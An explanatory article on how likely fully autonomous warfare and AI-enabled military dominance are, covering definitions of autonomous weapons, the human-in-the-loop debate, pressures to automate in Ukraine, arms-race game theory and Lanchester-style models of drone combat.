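# How likely are fully autonomous warfare and AI-enabled military dominance, and what would drive them?

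## What fully autonomous war and AI military dominance would mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer vehicles and guide weapons. One common prediction is that machines will come to fight wars by themselves, choosing and attacking targets without a human decision. Another is that AI will give one state a military advantage that its rivals cannot offset. Either prediction could come true without the other.

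War could become fully autonomous without giving either side dominance. If two neighbours each field large numbers of cheap drones that find and strike vehicles on their own, neither gains much unless its drones are better or more numerous, and the likely result is a front that neither can cross. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, gave a reason to expect AI to narrow some gaps between militaries. Rich states have long bought part of their advantage with training, but software needs no flying hours, so a weaker air force could field skilled "pilots" and the advantage would shrink. In the same interview, however, Husain predicted that dominance in AI would bring dominance on the battlefield.

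A state could also dominate while its officers approved every shot. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists seven capabilities that believers in AI dominance expect to matter, and autonomous weapons are only one of them. Others include new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and automated industry that multiplies production. None of these requires a machine to choose targets. For example, a country with ten times its enemy's missiles would probably win even if an officer had to approve each launch.

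### The steps of an attack

An attack is a chain of tasks, which soldiers call the "kill chain": searching for targets, identifying what turns up, deciding whether to attack, striking, and assessing the damage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) divides the chain further into tasks such as tracking, ranking targets and timing the shot. Engineers can automate any of these tasks and leave the rest to people, so the word "autonomous" covers very different machines.

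| Step | Landmine | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nobody; the mine waits where a person laid it | Person, through the drone's camera | Person | Machine, usually inside an area a person set |
| Identify | Nobody; enough pressure sets it off | Person | Person | Machine, by matching sensor data to a stored profile |
| Decide | The fuse | Person | Person | Machine |
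| Strike | Mine | Person steers to impact | Software steers the last stretch | Machine |
| Assess | Nobody | Person, often with a second drone | Person, if another camera is watching | Person or another sensor, sometimes nobody |

Landmines are an awkward case for definitions of autonomous weapons. In an AFP report that Gulf News carried in November 2026, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described an anti-personnel mine as autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. But a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or search for targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes mines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

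A remotely piloted drone is at the other end. It is uncrewed, but a person performs every step that involves judgement. Terminal guidance automates only the last stretch of the flight. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives onto its target, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the data link, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts. The operator still picked the target and flew the drone most of the way. The software kept the enemy from saving the target by jamming the radio.

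The standard definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than most of the debate about them. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect an enemy radar by its emissions, fly at it and destroy it. The crew that launched a Harpy had decided to attack radars in the area without knowing which one it would hit.

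The definition therefore depends on what "select" means. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the word as the core of the concept and finds it odd that diplomats have paid so little attention to its meaning after debating for two years whether to put "identify" next to it. Sari (2026) compares the Pentagon's wording with that of the chair of the UN expert group, and both refer to selecting and engaging targets without a human. Setting limits beforehand is different from selecting a target. If an officer orders a weapon to attack any radar of a given type inside a given area, the machine still selects the target, and under the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) the officer's instructions do not take the weapon out of the category. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) likewise says that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon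 will strike, or exactly when or where.

Some attacks can be hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones search the area and attack whichever ones they find. It is unclear whether the commander's choice still covers those attacks.

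The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties gave experts two years to draft an instrument, whose legal force is still undecided.

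Decision-support software falls outside all of these definitions because it does not attack anything and so is not a weapon. It finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, which a person then approves. It can still do most of the search and identification, and de Roucy-Rochegonde asks what supervision would ensure that the approving officer exercises judgement instead of rubber-stamping a list. A force could automate much of its targeting this way without fielding any autonomous weapons.

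### Where the human stands

Military writers describe the human role in an attack as in, on or out of a decision "loop." With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual attack, although somebody activated the weapon and chose roughly where and when to use it.

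These positions are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. The Congressional Research Service counts "fire and forget" missiles as in-the-loop weapons because a person picked the target, even though some of them can't be recalled after launch. A person on the loop can stop an engagement only if there is time to intervene, and an engagement that lasts two seconds leaves almost none.

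The same weapon can also be classified in more than one way. The Altius drones, built by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves. Anduril marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A reporter could accurately call the Altius autonomous because of what it can do, or semi-autonomous because of how it is used.

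This is one reason the press uses "fully autonomous" so loosely. Another is that a drone may take off, navigate and land by itself while a person makes every decision about force, so "autonomous" describes only the flying. The Pentagon's definition, printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so an "autonomous" weapon in a headline may have a person supervising it. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "Autonomous Warfare Command" for autonomous and robotic systems. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, illustrated the need for the command with Ukraine's drones, which it credited with letting forces strike remotely. When a drone is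 remotely controlled, a person still makes the decisions about force.

Fully autonomous warfare means that machines do the fighting and make the attack decisions across a whole operation. Using a fully autonomous weapon is not enough, because people can still run the rest of the war.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a war too fast for people appeared in China and the United States at about the same time. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, surveyed Chinese-language military writing and found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while humans planned, administered and commanded.

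Kania traces much of the excitement to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go and the PLA held high-level seminars on what the match meant for command. The analogy to war is weaker than this excitement suggests, because Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. Kania cautions that the writings show no settled doctrine or consensus on AI. She also describes the PLA as an army that centralises authority and distrusts subordinates, which could make its leaders as reluctant to delegate to machines as to junior officers.

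The American version is "hyperwar", an existing word that John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Husain redefined in 2017. They used it to mean a conflict in which, as American Security Project quotes them, "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. Husain was selling AI, so some caution about his forecasts is warranted. But his claims in the C4ISRNET interview were milder than the term suggests. He expected a human to keep pulling the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and he left the choice to start a war with people.

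Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, brought these ideas to a wide readership in *Army of None* (2018) and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). In *Hyperwar*, an extract from the later book, he quotes the Chinese officer Chen Hanghui on the singularity and sets the passage beside Allen and Husain's work. Scharre himself worries about escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Leaders might choose to start a war and then find they could not contain it or end it when they wished.

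The prediction about dominance has a different origin. It comes from writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and the superintelligence that might follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead large enough for complete world domination. Amadori and colleagues use the term for overwhelming military and economic superiority over the rest of the world. They group the experts who expect it under a "dominance doctrine", and point out that this doctrine assumes the winner can control its own AI. What they call the "replacement doctrine" is the view that AI will take over much human work but won't yield military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Battle speed, which is central to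 the idea of hyperwar, plays little part in this debate.

### Two ladders of outcomes

A probability of "autonomous war" or "AI dominance" means little until it attaches to a particular outcome. For autonomy, four outcomes are worth separating.

In an *isolated autonomous strike*, a weapon sent out to attack picks its own target and hits it without anyone approving the choice. One well-documented case is enough to show that this has happened. Weapons have been able to do this since the Harpy, and there are disputed or unconfirmed reports of newer drones doing it in Libya and Ukraine.

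*Routine fielding* means that armed forces buy such weapons in quantity, train with them and use them as a matter of course. It covers only weapons sent out to find and attack targets, because if defensive systems counted, it would already have happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defences have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. AFP reported in November 2026 that the weapons under discussion in Geneva were not yet in widespread use.

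In *battles mainly between machines*, machines on both sides do most of the fighting and choose most of the targets. A battle between remotely piloted drones would not qualify, even if few soldiers were nearby. Scharre's account of swarms suggests that such battles might be fundamentally different because software could coordinate thousands of units moving independently. Human squads number roughly seven to fourteen because people cannot coordinate many more. In 2023, he thought swarming on the scale of a whole battlefield was "likely decades away, if at all", but he offered no calculation, and much of the recent progress in AI came later.

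*Whole operations without human attack decisions.* Machines plan and carry out all the attacks in an operation, such as the seizure of an island. People still set the goals and may be able to intervene. This is fully autonomous warfare in the strict sense. Evidence that a drone once chose its own target is of very little use in judging how near such warfare is.

The scale for military advantage has three levels. The lowest is a *local edge*, where one side does better in a certain place or kind of fight, for instance because its drones keep working despite enemy jamming. How long the edge lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology and the skill to use it from the first user to others. Opponents may also counter the technology without copying it.

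The level above that is *conventional superiority*, the ability to defeat a rival's non-nuclear forces in a sustained war. Whether better AI leads there depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. If AI mostly helps defenders, the leading state might become very hard to invade but not gain the power to invade anyone else.

The highest level is *superiority that also defeats nuclear retaliation*. Only this amounts to a decisive military advantage, the ability to defeat or coerce any rival, nuclear-armed rivals included, at acceptable cost. The obstacle is second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Husain named the calculation that matters when he asked how many ballistic missiles a defence can expect to intercept, and simple arithmetic shows how demanding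 it is. Suppose that *n* warheads survive the first attack and that the defence stops each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is

$$P(\text{none}) = p^{\,n}.$$

If 100 warheads survive and the defence is 99% reliable against each one, the chance of stopping them all is about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% takes either a reliability of about 99.9% per warhead or destroying enough of the arsenal beforehand that the 99% defence faces only ten. In a real defence, failures may come together, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. For the same reliability per warhead, this makes stopping every warhead more likely than calculated here, where failures are treated as independent, but it also means that a failure could let through most of the warheads instead of one or two. The odds also depend on the rival, so a state that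 could disarm a small nuclear power might still be unable to neutralise Russia's arsenal.

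## Why armed forces remove people from combat decisions, and why they keep them

Several of armed forces' reasons for automating combat apply strongly to one step of an attack, such as steering the weapon, but only weakly to choosing the target. For example, a reason to remove the pilot from an aircraft is not necessarily a reason to remove people from the decision to fire. The prospects for fully autonomous warfare depend on how many steps of an attack each reason applies to.

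### Jammed links and short warnings

Most drones in Ukraine in 2024 were remotely piloted, so they depended on a radio link that the enemy could jam. One solution is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone on its final approach to the target. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described a version he saw on a Ukrainian test range, made by a developer who was "essentially a guy in his garage." The very simple software picked out some pixels and kept the drone centred on them.

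Jamming affects the choice of target only when it cuts the link before the drone is close enough for its software to lock on. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that target recognition in combat now works at about one kilometre on average, up from 300 metres. If a jammer cuts the video two kilometres from the target, the pilot may never see anything to lock onto. The drone is then wasted unless it can find and choose a target by itself.

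Armed forces can also get around jamming without more autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot disrupt, so the pilot stays in control to the end. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* notes that cables have trade-offs, and War Room (2025) reports that countermeasures are already in development. How strongly jamming pushes armed forces towards autonomy therefore depends on whether cables and better radios keep working.

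Speed is a more direct reason to remove people from the decision. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers its last kilometre in 20 seconds, so a defender who needs 20 seconds to approve a shot will be too late. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. American policy already allows such systems to fire when troops defend bases and vehicles.

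The argument from speed is much weaker for offence. A defender has to respond before an incoming drone arrives, but an attacker usually chooses when to strike a bridge or a depot and can take a minute to think. Speed matters to attackers mainly when targets move, hide or shoot back. Anyone who expects a whole war to be fought at machine speed has to assume that most other kinds of fighting will come under the same time pressure as air defence.

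### Too few people

The number of drones has grown faster than the number of people who can fly them. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) cites a member of a Ukrainian drone unit who said basic training for a new pilot takes at least three months. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use a drone with automated guidance in half an hour to a day. Goncharuk, who runs a company that develops autonomous systems, also wants one person to supervise several machines.

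Supervision runs into simple arithmetic, however. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to look at a proposed target and approve or reject it. That person clears three targets a minute. If the machines propose 30 a minute, the number of supervisors needed is

$$N = \frac{30 \times 20}{60} = 10.$$

With only one supervisor, 27 of the 30 targets go unreviewed. If the human is in the loop, meaning that each attack needs approval, the machines hold fire on those 27 and most of their capacity goes unused. If the human is on the loop, able to intervene but not required to approve, the machines attack the 27 anyway, and the supervisor has in effect no part in nine out of ten attacks.

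Even ten supervisors would be too few in practice, because targets arrive at uneven intervals. If 50 arrive in one minute, 20 are left waiting, and the backlog never clears because the normal flow already occupies all ten people.

A commander can have one person approve all 30 targets by cutting each review to two seconds, but that is barely enough time to look at the picture. Alternatively, software can handle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. If it forwards one target in ten, a single supervisor can spend the full 20 seconds on each, but the software decides the other nine and determines which cases count as doubtful. Under either arrangement, the force can report that a human supervises its weapons.

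Some armed forces are automating because they have too few soldiers, which is a separate problem from having too few operators. Ukraine is fighting a much larger army, and the officers and manufacturers CSIS interviewed wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat. In other countries, the shortage comes from falling birth rates. Kim reports in *Indo-Pacific Defense Forces Embrace Robotics For Readiness* that South Korea plans to use AI surveillance to help reduce its troops along the northern border from about 22,000 to 6,000. Kim also quotes Stephen Nagy, a professor in Tokyo, who calls demography "an accelerator, not the engine" and also points to changing threats and precision warfare.

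Armed forces that are short of soldiers turn first to uncrewed systems, which may still need many people. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS reports that people steered all the machines remotely, so the attack kept soldiers out of danger but still needed operators. A shortage of people becomes a reason to automate decisions only when operators also become scarce.

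The wish to avoid casualties has a similar limit. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine whose company builds humanoid robots, says that people find an armed robot frightening until they consider that the alternative is someone's son or daughter. This is a good reason to send a machine into a building first. It is not much of a reason to let the machine decide whom to shoot there, since an operator a few kilometres back is also out of the room. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* describes a promotional video from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, in which robots clear enemy positions while people control them from a safe distance. (Lower casualties may also make leaders readier to go to war, which is a separate political risk.)

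### Cheap parts

Autonomous guidance is becoming more affordable. The guidance modules that CSIS describes consist of a chip with software and sometimes a camera, and most are smaller than a bar of soap. Ukrainian firms build them with open-source image-recognition software and train small models that run on cheap chips.

The economics is easy to work out. If a drone costs *c* and hits its target with probability *p*, each hit costs *c*/*p* on average. A module that costs *m* and raises the probability to *q* lowers the cost per hit whenever

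$$m < c\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right).$$

If a guidance module raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from one in five to three in five, the module is worth buying for up to twice the price of the drone. The return is largest where jamming is worst, because drones without the module are least likely to hit their targets there.

Low cost makes it a small step to let a weapon choose its target once a force has bought guidance, because the camera and processor are already on board, but it is not in itself a reason to take that step. Low cost also means that armies no longer control the supply of the technology. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) warned that a military ban might be impractical because equivalent or better technology could be commercially available.

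AI-enhanced drones are cheap, but they were still a small share of Ukraine's supply in 2024. CSIS counts 10,000 that Ukraine began buying that year, equal to 0.5 percent of total production of about two million.

### The fear of being second

Armed forces may automate because they expect the enemy to. Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, told The Washington Post in October 2026 that his greatest worry was Russia being faster to build fully autonomous drones that need no communications link. He said Ukraine should build them first and leave regulation for later. Prensa Libre carried the interview as *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*.

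A simple game shows when this fear leads to automation that neither side wants. States A and B each choose whether to keep human approval of attacks or to automate. The payoffs are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets the worst result, so if A expects B to automate, A should automate too. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, and the states' expectations determine which one they reach. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from automating. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that prefer mutual restraint will therefore both automate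 if each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back.

This result depends on the payoffs. If good defences, or the ability to catch up quickly, raise the payoff of being left behind from 0 to 1, the confidence required falls from two-thirds to one-half. But if automating alone brings a larger advantage, worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by automating whatever the other does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the other side no longer gives either side a reason to hold back.

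Verification can make restraint the better choice even in that case. Suppose inspectors or spies discover cheating with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to automate too, so that both end up with 2. The cheater's expected payoff is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint if *d* exceeds one-third. Detection doesn't have to be certain, but it has to happen before the cheater can use the advantage.

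A verifiable agreement to keep human approval is hard to arrange for autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but human approval may be only a setting in a drone's software, and the drone looks the same with the setting on or off. A state could also require approval in peacetime and drop the requirement on the first day of a war.

False beliefs about rivals can also drive this competition. In *Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings points out that a state can fairly easily act as if it had advanced military AI, and that its rivals may then spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work. Horowitz and Kahn's introduction adds that states that believe they are in a race may skimp on safety. In a memo to American commanders, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, Pete Hegseth openly accepted a similar trade-off.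 He wrote that "speed wins" and judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

The game does not fit every rivalry, because it assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. An outnumbered country in the middle of a war may not. Fedorov also said that Ukraine needs technology to defeat the Russians, which is a reason to automate even if Russia promised not to and inspections confirmed that it had kept its promise.

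### Why judgement is hard to automate

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove people from targeting completely. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make the best-known theoretical argument against that outcome in *Prediction and Judgment*, concluding that relying on AI makes people more important in war.

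They split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a tank. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the tank justifies the danger to the house next to it. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the demand for judgement because the two are used together, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. An army that can suddenly identify a thousand possible targets a day must also decide whether to attack each one.

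*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, finds the same pattern in military history. Guided weapons let smaller forces do the work of massed bombing, but they required more complex command, with larger headquarters and better-educated staff. Machines moved human work to other parts of the decision rather than eliminating it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that how much a force can automate depends on the quality of its data and the clarity of its goals. Logistics and administration have plenty of data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of the work. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but disputed goals, so people must guide the software. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, automation is dangerous because an autonomous weapon may fire on civilians or its own side. Strategy and command usually lack both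 good data and clear goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most military operations to lack at least one of these, and they do not expect war to be completely automated.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory still leaves room for automation, because they accept that people can sometimes make a judgement in advance and apply it to many cases. For example, an officer can declare every radar of a certain type in a certain stretch of sea a target and leave the rest to machines. Decisions then concentrate at the top of the organisation. How much of war can be automated therefore depends on how often people can judge targets in advance, which is harder in a village where fighters and families share the same streets.

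Human judgement can therefore become more valuable even as fewer people exercise it. An officer who writes the rules for a thousand strikes makes a far more important decision than any drone pilot, but nobody approves the individual strikes. Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that people are important, humans might still be out of the loop in most attacks.

Better AI could also weaken the argument. In 2020 the authors treated AI as a tool for prediction from data. Goncharuk expects later systems to interpret a commander's intent and plan how to carry it out. If software could reliably predict what the commander would have decided in an unforeseen situation, many judgements would become predictions that software could make easily. The commander would still have to supply the aims, but might do so in one conversation before the operation instead of through hundreds of decisions during it.

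### Errors, decoys and repairs

Image-recognition software often fails on things that differ from its training data, including objects seen from unusual angles, which are common in war. Cummings gives the example of a system that mistook a school bus for a punching bag, a motor scooter for a parachute and a fire truck for a bobsled when they were shown from such angles.

Ukraine's experience suggests that this problem delays projects more often than it ends them. Early in the invasion, a volunteer team trained models on roadside camera footage to recognise Russian vehicles. When the Russians withdrew from the north and the fighting changed, CSIS reports, those models became less useful and the team had to adapt its work to drone footage. The makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft by their sound, need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone.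 That delay is tolerable in a long war but could take up most of a short one.

Error rates should fall as AI improves, but total errors may not. At 30 attacks a minute, a system that is wrong 1% of the time makes 18 mistaken attacks an hour. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces that to about two, but the total returns to 18 if the force uses the better system to attack ten times as many targets an hour.

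Enemy deception is harder to overcome because the enemy adapts too. Horowitz and Kahn describe how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a model turtle so that software reliably mistook it for a rifle. An opponent could also corrupt the data used to train the software. Deception also works on people, and CSIS says Ukrainian software sees through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Better AI may therefore defeat today's decoys without stopping enemies from devising new ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that an opponent facing a machine that is good at one problem will try to change the problem, for instance by attacking the alliance supporting an army instead of the army's tanks.

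Armies are also slow to adopt new weapons. Goncharuk blames scarce data, too few test ranges and procurement cycles that last decades, and he insists that engineers already understand most of the technology. CSIS, drawing on dozens of interviews, concluded in early 2025 that the AI itself was not yet good enough, citing sensors that fail in bad weather and trouble tracking fast or camouflaged targets. The two accounts are partly compatible, but Goncharuk has an interest in blaming buyers. Shephard Media's *Clearer military requirements could unlock UGV market growth* supports him on one point, that armies outside Ukraine and Israel have adopted ground robots slowly and haphazardly, although the machines have proved useful in Ukraine. Better software will not speed up procurement, but a war or pressure from a minister might.

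Armed forces also need people for physical work, such as charging batteries, loading munitions, clearing mud from tracks and recovering broken machines. The Indian Express notes that even after assaults by ground robots alone, soldiers have to occupy and hold the position. CBN describes a proposal, not yet carried out, to station humanoid robots with drones around the Pacific to maintain them. This dependence on people is likely to fade more slowly than the others because ending it requires better robotic hands, motors and power supplies as well as better software. But it has little bearing on who chooses the targets, since a drone that needs a mechanic every evening can still attack without supervision during the day.

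### Control and legal duty

Officers dislike weapons that behave unpredictably. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces keep engagement decisions with people, even though they want as much autonomy as possible everywhere else. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) point out in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* that trusting machines too little or too much is dangerous. Units leave software switched off if they distrust it and approve whatever appears on the screen if they trust it too much.

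Human review looks less worthwhile as targeting software becomes more reliable. Suppose the software makes mistakes on 5% of its targets, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target and catches half of the mistakes. Preventing one wrongful attack then takes an average of 40 reviews, or about 13 minutes. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it takes 400 reviews and more than two hours. The reviewer will probably also get worse at spotting mistakes because they are so rare. A commander short of people will be increasingly tempted to stop the reviews.

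The wish for control can even lead a government to favour machines. If it distrusts its junior officers, it might prefer weapons that follow its instructions exactly, provided it believes that they will. Better AI would then make the wish for control a reason to adopt autonomous weapons rather than a reason to hold back.

The legal reason for keeping people in these decisions is less sensitive to progress in AI. Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must call it off if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Weighing that harm against the advantage is what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement, and recognising tanks more accurately does not settle how much harm is excessive. States disagree about whether a person must make that assessment for each attack or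 may make it in advance for a whole area. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, the duty to take precautions could become an argument for using them, as The Cipher Brief already argues for air defence, but someone would still have to answer for attacks that went wrong.

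## Models of how AI shifts military advantage

If rival armies all automate, the gains could go to the side with the best machines, the side with the most machines, or neither. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the research institute RAND, Burdette and colleagues (2026) split the problem into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary, and advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set the aims and local units choose the means.

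### Quantity against quality

The United States has long preferred a few excellent aircraft to many ordinary ones. According to CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law*, Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, found in 1979 that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. AI makes buying many ordinary aircraft more attractive. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises RAND's argument that a robot aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or trained pilot, and that an air force can store it for years like a missile.

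To compare numbers with quality, the RAND team used equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War. Suppose that two forces have *A* and *B* aircraft, and that each aircraft destroys enemies at a rate of *α* on the first side and *β* on the second. Losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\beta B,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-\alpha A.$$

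Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant throughout the fight, which is known as the square law. A side's strength is its lethality times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. Doubling a force's lethality therefore doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it. An extra aircraft both adds fire and gives the enemy another target to deal with.

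If 100 costly drones fight 250 cheap ones, and each costly drone is four times as lethal as a cheap one, the costly force has a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the cheap force has 250² = 62,500. The cheap drones win with 150 left, which is the square root of the difference in strength.

The result reverses if the drones can't all fight at once. Suppose they meet in a passage so narrow that only one from each side can shoot at a time. The battle becomes a series of duels, and the extra cheap drones have to wait their turn. Strength now follows a linear law, lethality times numbers, which gives 400 for the costly force and 250 for the cheap one. The costly drones win with about 37 left. The linear law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then offers more targets. With between 200 and 400 cheap drones, the winner depends on which law applies.

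The square law requires aimed fire, enemies within range of every shooter, and shooters that switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the old one. Hills, smoke and short-range weapons push combat towards the linear law. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* adds that concentrating forces stops helping once there is no room for more units. AI software that divides targets among drones brings a swarm closer to the square law, but an enemy can push it back towards the linear law by cutting the links between them.

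Timing matters as much as coordination. The cheap force loses, with no change in its size or quality, if its 250 drones arrive in two waves of 125. The 100 costly drones have about 78 left after destroying the first wave and about 47 after destroying the second.

In a RAND example reported by ScienceBlog, 950 cheap drones beat 300 aircraft that are nine times as lethal. The nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so three times as many Mustangs were enough to cancel the jet's advantage. The RAND team suspects that nine to one is about the largest advantage in lethality any side can achieve against a capable rival.

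On this account, AI changes the balance by making aircraft cheaper. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 cheap aircraft cost about as much as 202 expensive ones, so the winning side also spends a third less than the losing side. Under the square law, buying more of the cheaper aircraft is the better choice when the price ratio exceeds the square root of the lethality ratio. At 4.7 to one, an expensive aircraft would have to be more than 22 times as lethal as a cheap one to be worth its price.

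Under the linear law, however, the 300 expensive aircraft win and about 194 survive. To win, the cheap side would need more than 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the expensive force. The price comparison is also between a drone and a crewed jet. Removing the pilot should make a high-end fighter cheaper too, although its sensors, engines and stealth would still cost a lot.

Lanchester's square law is better evidence that numbers can offset quality than that they will in a given war, because his equations leave out retreat, ammunition limits, replacements and the waste of several missiles on one target. The equations also treat destroying the enemy force as the goal, but 300 bombers that wreck a port may have won even if none returns. They leave out range too, and cheap short-range drones may never reach the battle, which is a serious problem in the Pacific.

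### When both sides grow

Lanchester's laws imply that doubling both sides' forces doesn't change the outcome, because only the ratios matter. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this is often wrong. They note that the offence-defence balance is commonly defined as the ratio of attacker to defender spending that the attacker needs to win. This implies that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. But a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, since attackers can go around it. Germany went around the Maginot Line in 1940, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

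"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" finds that when both sides invest more, the increase can favour attack at low levels of investment and defence at high levels. At first, the attacker gains the strength to exploit places that the defender covers poorly. Later, the defender covers so much that few such places remain.

An invented case shows how this could work with drone swarms. A country has 20 depots, and each air-defence battery fully protects one of them. An attacker needs 50 drones to destroy an unprotected depot. Both sides expand together, with the attacker fielding ten drones for every battery the defender fields.

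| Drones | Batteries | Unprotected depots | Depots destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 150 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

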